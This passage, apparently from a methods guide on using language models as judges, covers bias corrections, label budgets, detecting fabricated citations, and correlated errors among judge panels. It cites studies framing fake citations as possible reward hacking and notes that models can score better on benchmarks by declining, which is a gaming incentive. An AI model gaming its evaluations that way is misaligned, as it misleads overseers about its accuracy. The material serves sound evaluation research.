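Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. The first is whether J is high enough for each model, because the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J and becomes unstable when J is low. With Mistral Large in biology, J was 0.094 for Gemma 3, with an interval that included zero. Correcting Gemma 3 with its own error rates therefore gave an interval from 0% to 100%.

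The second check is ΔJ, the judge's J for one model minus its J for the other. A ΔJ far from zero means the judge's error rates differ between the models, so evaluators should not apply the same correction to both.

| Judge and subject | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen | ΔJ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Gemma 4, biology | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |
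| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Gemma 4, mathematics | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |

The checks clearly flag the biology results. In mathematics, both intervals for ΔJ include zero, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead.

An interval that includes zero may also include differences large enough to matter. Even with 430 labelled questions per model, the interval for Mistral Large in mathematics runs from almost no difference to a difference of a quarter. When two models are nearly tied, a small difference in error rates can create a false winner.

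A more basic problem is that ΔJ can be zero even when the judge clearly favours one model. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 for A, and 0.8 and 0.7 for B. J is 0.5 for both models, but the judge is more lenient towards A. If both models are 70% accurate, A's pass rate is 75% and B's is 65%. Correcting both pass rates with B's error rates gives 90% for A and 70% for B, a false gap of 20 points.

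Fiedler's formula for the error in A's score explains why. When evaluators correct A with B's error rates, the error is

[θ × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − θ) × (A's specificity − B's)] / B's J

where θ is A's true accuracy. Leniency towards A raises its sensitivity and lowers its specificity. These changes cancel in ΔJ but add together in the error.

Evaluators should therefore compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately between the two models. This would have flagged Mistral Large in mathematics, where its sensitivity was 0.060 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen (interval 0.021 to 0.099). It would also have helped in engineering, where the same judge's specificity was 0.159 lower for Gemma 3. The interval for ΔJ in engineering included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 0.208 when its true lead was 0.012. Separate checks can still miss a false lead. With Gemma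 4 as the judge in mathematics, the false lead appeared even though neither rate differed significantly between the models.

A raw comparison can also be right by luck. In law, Mistral Large had a J below 0.2 for both models and greatly overrated both. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the raw difference was +0.025, almost the same as the true +0.026. The errors might not cancel for another pair of models.

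### How many labels does a comparison need?

In the example of A and B, suppose people label 100 randomly chosen answers from each model, and the judge grades so many others that chance error in its pass rates is negligible. The standard formulas give these 95% margins of error for each model's accuracy:

| Method | Model A (J = 0.4) | Model B (J = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.0 points | ±9.0 points |
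| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | ±18.2 points | ±9.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±8.1 points | ±6.5 points |

For A, using the human labels alone is much better than applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ improves on the human labels alone, but the margin of error for the difference between A and B is still about 10 points. If the two labelled samples are independent, reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,700 labels per model with PPI++ and 4,000 with human labels alone.

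The ranking in the table holds more generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that unless the judge is perfect, the Rogan–Gladen estimate varies more in large samples than even the simple version of prediction-powered inference, which fixes λ at 1. For pass-or-fail verdicts on randomly sampled answers, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be.

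They also tested the methods on users' votes from Chatbot Arena. Claude Opus 4 faced three other models in 414 to 494 comparisons each, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the possible win rates.

But the PPI++ intervals are also wide. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added little precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues also found that the judges' error rates varied with the model Claude was compared against. GPT-5.2's J was 0.46 when Claude faced Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when Claude faced Qwen3-235B. With so few labels, chance could explain that difference.

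Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854. At 0.9, the correction helps only when the model's true score is between 17% and 83%. In Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, a model from 2023, none of the seven judges tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

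Correcting a good ranking with too few human labels can make it worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models from 2023 by win rate on 100 random splits of the data and counted how often the ranking exactly matched the one from human votes.

| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Exact ranking, uncorrected | Exact ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
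| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The raw win rates from GPT-4.1's judgments already put the models in nearly the right order. Correcting them with 10% of the human votes as labels added more random error than the bias it removed, but using 40% helped.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

A small labelled sample can produce implausible estimates of a judge's error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) therefore restrict each rate to a range. Within those ranges, they estimate the judge's two error rates together with the graded model's failure rate, choosing the values that best fit all the labels and verdicts.

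The ranges come from the labelled sample. For example, if the judge passed 45 of 50 correct answers, the method would restrict the judge's sensitivity to roughly 0.83 to 0.94, the middle 75% of plausible values. More labels narrow the range.

The method accepts a small bias in return for less random variation. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about the same gain as adding 10% more labels. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and using a separate range for each group increased the reduction to about 30% when labels were scarce. The models graded in these tests were small or older, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B and Alpaca-7B.

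The main risk comes from setting the limits by assumption. Shen and colleagues, who studied estimates for one model at a time, prove that if evaluators fix the error rates at wrong values, some bias remains however much data they collect. In a comparison, limits based on B's answers could be wrong for A, which would bring back the problem that a shared correction has.

### The limit on saving labels

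Better statistical methods cannot replace most of the human labels with a weak judge's verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no better than the model it grades, its verdicts can at most double the effective number of human labels. With 500 labels and unlimited verdicts, the estimate is at best as precise as one from 1,000 labels alone.

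The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The true scores and the judge's verdicts are both binary, such as right or wrong.
- The labelled answers are a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the question.
- The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right.

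The theorem's last condition formalizes the assumption that the judge is no better than the model. This assumption is most realistic when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

The proof depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. With unlimited verdicts, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). Under the stated conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2.

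High agreement does not guarantee a high correlation. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the answer key 90% of the time. Its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, so using it does not reduce the number of human labels needed.

The factor is often well below 2 even when the judge is better than the model. In the example, each model is right 70% of the time, and the judge agrees with the key on 78% of A's answers and 87% of B's, but the factor is only 1.24 for A and 1.93 for B.

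Dorner and colleagues found the same with real models on MMLU and MT-Bench. With binary verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading judges of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The theorem does not depend on a particular model, so it also applies to a current judge whenever the newer model it grades is right at least as often as the judge's verdicts are.

A judge can save more human labels when checking an answer is easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a reference answer or working software tests. For prediction-powered inference, the limit on the reduction in labels rises to a factor of 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the graded model, and to a factor of 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Sampling separately from easy and hard questions can also help, but Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely raised the factor above 2 for the strongest models.

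## Can a judge tell a model that fabricates less from one that fabricates more convincingly?

A judge can reliably tell a model that fabricates less from one that fabricates more convincingly only if it can check the facts, for example against an answer key, the cited source or a web search. Otherwise it has to rely on how plausible an answer looks, and a model that fabricates convincingly may seem to fabricate less. Judges that can check facts still make errors, and in recent studies those errors varied with the subject and how obscure the cited work was. To interpret a difference in reported fabrication rates, evaluators need to know how often the judge catches each model's fabrications and how often it wrongly flags each model's sound answers.

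### One gap, three causes

Suppose a judge flags every answer that it thinks contains a fabrication, and evaluators publish the share of answers it flagged. If f is the share of answers that really contain fabrications, then

reported rate = f × catch rate + (1 − f) × false-alarm rate

This is the previous section's pass-rate formula, written for flags instead of passes. The catch rate, the share of fabricated answers the judge flags, is its specificity, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus its sensitivity.

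| | Answers with fabrications | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 8% | 18% |
| Model A, if it fabricates more | 31% | 60% | 8% | 24% |
| Model A, if its fabrications are easier to spot | 20% | 88% | 8% | 24% |
| Model A, if the judge flags its answers more readily | 20% | 70% | 12.5% | 24% |

The judge reports the same gap between A and B in all three cases, but A fabricates more in only one of them. The last case can happen if A cites works that the judge has trouble finding, or if a different judge graded A.

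### Signal detection theory

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can detect something from how ready they are to report it. Applied to a judge, the theory assumes that every answer gets a suspicion score and that the judge flags answers scoring above some threshold. Scores for sound answers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for fabrications follow a curve of the same width centred on a higher value, d′ ("d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the better the judge discriminates. A judge that flags more readily has a lower threshold, which raises both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate.

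Evaluators can calculate d′ from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The table compares two judges on a set of answers, 20% of which contain fabrications.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0.84 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 32% |
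| Judge 2 | 60% | 8% | 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.12 + 0.064 = 18.4% |

The two judges distinguish fabricated answers from sound ones about equally well, but one reports nearly twice as much fabrication as the other. Judge 2 comes close to the true rate of 20% only because its errors nearly cancel. In every 100 answers, it misses 8 fabrications and wrongly flags about 6 sound answers. If only 5% of the answers contained fabrications, Judge 2 would report 10.6%.

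Like other differences in strictness, a difference in thresholds matters mainly when different judges grade the two models.

Convincing fabrications cause a different problem because they lower the judge's d′ for one model. Suppose B fabricates in 20% of its answers and A in 30%, but Judge 2's d′ is only 0.66 for A. At the same threshold, the judge catches only 23% of A's fabrications, so it flags 12.5% of A's answers and 18.4% of B's. At Judge 1's lower threshold, the rates rise to 27% and 32%, but A still looks better.

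### What a judge can check

Without a source, a judge can only compare an answer with what it learned in training and rate its plausibility. If it has the cited source, it can check whether the source supports the claim. If it can search, it can check whether the source exists, but it must also read the source to catch a real article cited for a claim that isn't in it. A judge that sees only a quoted passage can check the claim against the passage but cannot tell whether the passage is genuine.

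A confident tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is fabricated. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B which articles of two data-protection laws covered various matters. The models could say that no such article existed or that they were unsure. They reported a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91.1% of their fabricated citations. Their average confidence was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers.

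The fabrications were also plausible. On answerable questions about the Saudi data-protection law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. When asked directly for an article of that law, the models were right only 7% to 40% of the time, compared with 94% to 100% for the EU's GDPR. A judge with similar gaps in its knowledge would have little chance of noticing the fabrications. Alrajeh avoided this problem by scoring the answers against an answer key.

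In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how much access to tools helps a judge find errors. They planted five kinds of error in excerpts from US appellate briefs filed before 2022, and added 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors when it had only the text, and 84.4% when it also had search tools and a free database of court opinions.

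The gain depended on what the judge could look up. With tools, GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Page numbers for many cases are available only in commercial databases. Most models found over 80% of non-existent cases, but they may catch fewer real fabrications, because the researchers created the fake citations by changing volume or page numbers to implausible values.

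With tools, GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, and only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the planted errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct.

False alarms were especially common for obscure cases. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test that a lookup in the free database didn't find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A judge that treats a missing record as proof of fabrication will therefore penalise a model that cites lesser-known cases. Some models cite such cases more than others. Liu and colleagues found that the cases cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited a median of over 500 times, while for one version of GPT-4o the median was 105.

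For their own comparison of models, the researchers checked every citation against the free database and Westlaw, a commercial one. About 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures count cases that don't exist and names that don't match the reference, but not real cases that don't support the claim.

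### Does the cited work support the claim?

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) compared five automated judges that decide whether a passage supports a claim. The judges assessed the same cited answers to scientific questions, written by four open Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 models. The most lenient judge found about 3% of citations unsupported in the simplest set-up, and the strictest found 14% to 18%.

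The researchers also tested the judges on 208 human-labeled scientific claims from the SciFact dataset. The last column applies the d′ formula to their results.

| Judge | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% | 1.4 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 1.3 |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% | 1.2 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% | 1.2 |

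Much like Judges 1 and 2, the five judges tell supported claims from unsupported ones about equally well but have very different thresholds. Three of them produce a continuous score, so they can also be compared on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the chance of scoring a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. It was similar for all three, at 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for AttrScore-3B and 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI.

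Evaluators can't use the SciFact error rates to correct the share of citations flagged in the models' answers. DeBERTa-NLI wrongly flagged 75% of supported claims on SciFact, but flagged only 18% of all citations in a sample of 300 from the models' answers. Its false-alarm rate must have been much lower on those answers, perhaps because the models' sentences stayed closer to the wording of the passages they cited.

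The judges also disagreed about which citations to flag. Goo and colleagues report agreement of 0.27 to 0.30 on flagged citations, where 1 means that two judges flagged exactly the same ones. Part of the disagreement comes from the judges' different thresholds. The published figures imply that AttrScore-3B flagged 13 of the 300 citations and DeBERTa-NLI flagged 53, with 9 in common. If DeBERTa-NLI's 53 had included all 13, agreement would still have been only 0.39. But thresholds explain less of the disagreement between AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o, which flagged 13 and 20 citations with only 5 in common.

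The researchers argue that a majority vote among such judges would not help, because the vote would have its own threshold and no link to the truth, though they did not test this. They recommend using human labels to set the threshold instead.

### Does the cited work exist?

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) provides an unusually detailed check of a judge that looks for fake citations. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any answers. Twelve open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. They included base models, which have only learned to predict text, and later versions trained to follow instructions. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none.

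Each model answered every question under four prompts. Asking for at least two academic citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% among the instruction-trained models. Among the base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they rarely cited anything under that prompt. But Naboulsi later added three models, including one base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

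The answers contained 40,840 citations. A program first looked each one up in five databases and labelled it real, fabricated or unverifiable. A Claude model with web search then reviewed the 31,980 citations that the program had not labelled real. The judge's task was only to decide whether each work existed, so the study does not measure how often real works failed to support the claims they were cited for. A citation with a wrong year or misspelled author still counted as real, but one that combined a real title with another paper's authors counted as fabricated.

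The first validation was less informative than its result suggests. The combined labels agreed with Naboulsi's own for 96% of 50 citations, but 88% were real, so calling every citation real would have scored 88%. Naboulsi therefore labelled another 150 citations from a sample with more fabrications. After weighting to represent the full set, the combined labels were 71.9% accurate, compared with 54.6% for calling every citation real.

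The errors depended on where a label came from:

| Source of the label | Label | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, overruling the database program | Real | 43 of 45 |
| Judge | Fabricated | 48 of 60 |
| Database program, not reviewed by the judge | Real | 12 of 20 |

In the middle row, 48 of the 60 "fabricated" verdicts were correct and 12 were false alarms, though the paper introduces "48 of 60" as a figure about false alarms. The judge was wrong in 20% of these verdicts but in only 4% of the "real" verdicts in the first row. It tended to call real works fake, which inflates reported fabrication.

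These fractions are calculated from citations grouped by verdict, so they are not catch or false-alarm rates, which require grouping citations by whether they are actually fabricated. Of the 73 citations that Naboulsi found to be fabricated, the combined labels had caught 57, or 78%. But the sampling depended partly on the labels, so the catch rate on the full set may differ.

Eight of the 20 citations that the program had accepted (last row of the table) were fabricated, so Naboulsi sent 6,852 accepted citations to the judge, which labeled 27% of them fabricated. This correction widened the gap in one of the main comparisons. Instruction-trained models now fabricated 28.4 percentage points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a long answer, up from 12.6 points with the original labels. The gap grew because answers to the citation prompt contained more citations that the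 program had accepted, so the original labels had missed more of their fabrications.

The judge's behaviour also changed during the study. It called 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of citations barely changed. It searched less during the middle period, but the share stayed high after it searched more again. When it rechecked 500 of the earlier citations, most of the verdicts it changed had been "unverifiable". Naboulsi found no clear sign that this shift had distorted the main comparisons, but the tests could have missed a small effect. If the judge had graded one model first and another last, the later one would have appeared to fabricate more.

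Errors probably varied by subject too. The judge had no access to the main case-law database. It settled nearly half of the legal citations after a single search and called 90% of those real. One search can confirm that a case exists without showing that the reference attached to it is correct, so the study may undercount legal fabrications. For medical citations, paywalls more often kept the judge from reaching a verdict.

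All the human labels came from Naboulsi alone. The study also contains no closed models, so its rates don't apply to current frontier systems.

### How factuality benchmarks grade

Benchmarks of factual knowledge avoid many of these problems by asking short questions with known answers. The judge only has to compare an answer with the key, so a plausible fabrication gains little. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 such questions and uses GPT-4.1 to mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its judge, a September 2025 preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, can also mark an answer as partly correct.

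*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages four benchmarks. One, FACTS Parametric, tests facts that a model should remember from training, and every answer must appear in Wikipedia. The other three test answers about images, from searches, and based on a supplied document. The average therefore combines remembering facts with staying faithful to a source, and a model may be good at only one.

A model can also fabricate less by declining to answer more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of the items, so by this measure they had equal knowledge. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the items and declined 31.2%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and declined 2.5%.

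Benchmarks differ in how much they reward this caution. The main score of SimpleQA Verified, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The AA-Omniscience Index gives 1 point for a correct answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining or for a partly correct answer, then multiplies the average by 100. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly.

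The table applies these formulas to the published SimpleQA Verified results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F1 | Correct minus wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 | 7.2 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 | −41.3 | 96% |

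Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave over four times as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate is nearly the same for the two Gemini models, although Pro gave far fewer wrong answers. It measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so it is a poor guide to how often a user will get a false one.

Subtracting points for wrong answers doesn't remove the incentive to decline. A model that refused every question would score 0 on the AA-Omniscience Index, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues note that no model came close to this, since even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

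### How well do the graders work?

To choose a grader, Jackson and colleagues compared four models with manual grading and picked the one that matched it best. Haas and colleagues ran the existing SimpleQA grader ten times on each answer, at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the answers whose grades varied most. This is a good way to find unclear grading rules, but it would miss an error that the grader made all ten times.

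*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared two graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on 4,160 short answers. They agreed on 98.2%, and most disagreements concerned answers that were only partly right or fitted no category. When the researchers read the disagreements, they found that Gemini was usually more accurate, which they expected because they had tuned the prompt for it. High agreement is reassuring for a task this simple, but it would mean less for long answers graded without an answer key, where both graders could mark the same fabrication as correct.

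An answer key doesn't settle every case. The instructions for the AA-Omniscience grader count "100.2 million" as correct when the key is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the key is 28. A model that gives more digits than the key could therefore lose points under the second example but not the first.

The best evidence that tone affects these graders comes from hedged answers. The original SimpleQA grader was inconsistent in grading some kinds of answers, including soft refusals, claims that the information did not exist, and correct answers with extra detail. Haas and colleagues rewrote the rules so that a hedged response counts as attempted only if it settles on one answer, and the grader ignores added detail that doesn't contradict the answer key.

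Errors on hedged answers would affect some models much more than others. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of questions and OpenAI's o3 declined 0.7%. If a grader mistook one refusal in ten for a wrong answer, it would add 6.5 percentage points to Claude's wrong answers and less than 0.1 to o3's. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because finding out would require counting the grader's errors separately for each model. There is also little direct evidence on whether a confident tone helps a false answer pass when the grader has an answer key.

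### A test with planted fabrications

Evaluators can measure a judge's catch and false-alarm rates for each model by planting fabrications in its answers:

1. Choose questions that both models answered, and keep only answers in which every claim is correct.
2. For each question, write one false claim, such as a citation to an article that doesn't exist, and one true claim of the same kind.
3. Make two versions of each model's answer, one with the false claim and one with the true claim. Match the wording, citation format and level of confidence to that model's usual style.
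4. Have the judge grade every version separately, with the same prompt and tools as in the benchmark.
5. Compare the two models' catch rates on the false versions and their false-alarm rates on the true ones.

Both models' answers contain the same false claim, so the claim itself is equally plausible in both. Any difference in how often the judge catches it must then come from the style or the rest of the answer. The version with a true claim helps show whether the judge is detecting the editing instead of the fabrication.

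The planted claims also need to be as hard to spot as real fabrications. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of easy unsupported citations, in which the cited passage came from the wrong part of the paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of harder ones, in which the passage was on topic but contradicted the claim. Evaluators can test the difficulty by asking people without access to sources to pick the false claim from each pair. If those people do much better than chance, the planted claims are too easy to spot.

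Evaluators must also confirm that an invented article doesn't exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and rejected any partial match, then used a language model to reject proposed works that were too close in meaning to real ones. Evaluators should use separate sets for works that don't exist and real works that don't support the claim, since a judge may catch one kind and miss the other. Some of the true claims should cite obscure sources, because Liu and colleagues found many false alarms on those.

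With 400 planted fabrications per model and catch rates near 60%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 7 points if the samples are independent. Using the same claims for both models should reduce that margin.

This test shows whether the judge treats the two styles alike, but not whether one model invents more plausible claims. To measure that, evaluators need fabrications the models produced themselves. People have to find these by checking a random sample of answers, because a sample of answers the judge flagged would leave out the fabrications it missed.

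Suppose Judge 2 catches 60% of the planted claims in both styles and 60% of B's own fabrications, but only 23% of A's. A's fabrications are then more convincing, and its reported rate of 12.5% is misleadingly lower than B's 18.4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (12.5 − 8) / (23 − 8) = 30% for A and (18.4 − 8) / (60 − 8) = 20% for B, but it is again imprecise for the model the judge does badly on. If the 23% comes from 100 fabrications, A's true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 66%. People would have had to check about 330 of A's answers to find those 100, and that check alone gives a rate of 30%, give or take 5 points.

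## Does agreement among judges, or with people, settle the matter?

Agreement among judges settles little unless they make different mistakes, and current judges make many of the same ones. Agreement with people is better evidence when a benchmark measures what people like, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because people also reward length and confidence and often miss factual errors.

### What a majority vote adds

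Suppose three judges each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the judges always err on the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Suppose the judges share a taste for longer answers. The worse answer is longer in one pair out of six, and each judge has a 70% chance of picking it. On all other pairs, each judge is right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy is still 80%. We can assume that the judges' errors are independent within each of these two groups of pairs.

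| Judges | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, identical errors | Accuracy, shared taste | Chance of a wrong verdict when the worse answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80% | 84.6% | 78% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 80% | 84.9% | 90% |

With the shared taste, going from three judges to nine barely improves accuracy, but it makes the panel more likely to choose the longer answer when that answer is worse. A very large panel would get all of those pairs wrong and all the others right, for an accuracy of 83.3%.

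### How many judges is a panel worth?

A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 reduce random error as much as 10 / 2.8 = 3.6 independent judges would, and no panel with that correlation, however large, can do better than 1 / 0.2 = 5. Because the formula covers only random error, it doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

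*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, from seven developers. One task, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with much newer judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2.

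| Panel | Study and test | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, seven developers | Kohli, MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| The same nine judges | Kohli, RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
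| Six frontier and five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

On MNLI, Kohli's panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Difficult items explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges.

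Choosing judges from different developers did not make their errors independent. Kohli's panel, with one judge per developer, was worth 1.9 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason first raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Adding weaker models to a frontier panel makes its errors more varied, but the mixed panel in the table was less accurate than the three strongest judges alone.

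Some of the overlap in strong judges' errors may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right is marked wrong. Suppose three judges each err independently on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are wrong. Each judge then appears to be wrong 7.7% of the time, close to the observed 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The measured error correlation would be 0.46, even though the judges' real errors are independent.

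Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed their results, but they report this check for small models, whose own frequent mistakes would hide the effect. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because other models had helped produce some of its labels. The correlation of 0.56 is therefore probably too high, though nobody knows by how much.

Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Ten judges grading 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same pair are not independent. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench 2. In 28% of the samples, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not. This happened in at most 2% of samples for mathematics.

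### Judges favour models that make similar mistakes

An unrelated judge can still favour a graded model that makes the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are by their answers to multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

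Observed agreement is the average chance that the two models pick the same option, based on the probabilities they give each one. Expected agreement is that chance for two independent models that are as accurate as the real pair and spread their wrong choices evenly. If both models are right 60% of the time on questions with ten options, their expected agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² / 9 ≈ 0.38. If they actually agree 60% of the time, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.36. Without this adjustment, any two accurate models would look similar because both usually choose the right answer.

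Nine judges, all open models from 2024, graded 39 models on 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflected ability, since accurate models tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

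The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy, while the judges graded free answers. The study also doesn't show that similarity causes the higher scores, but shared mistakes are a plausible cause, and they are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers.

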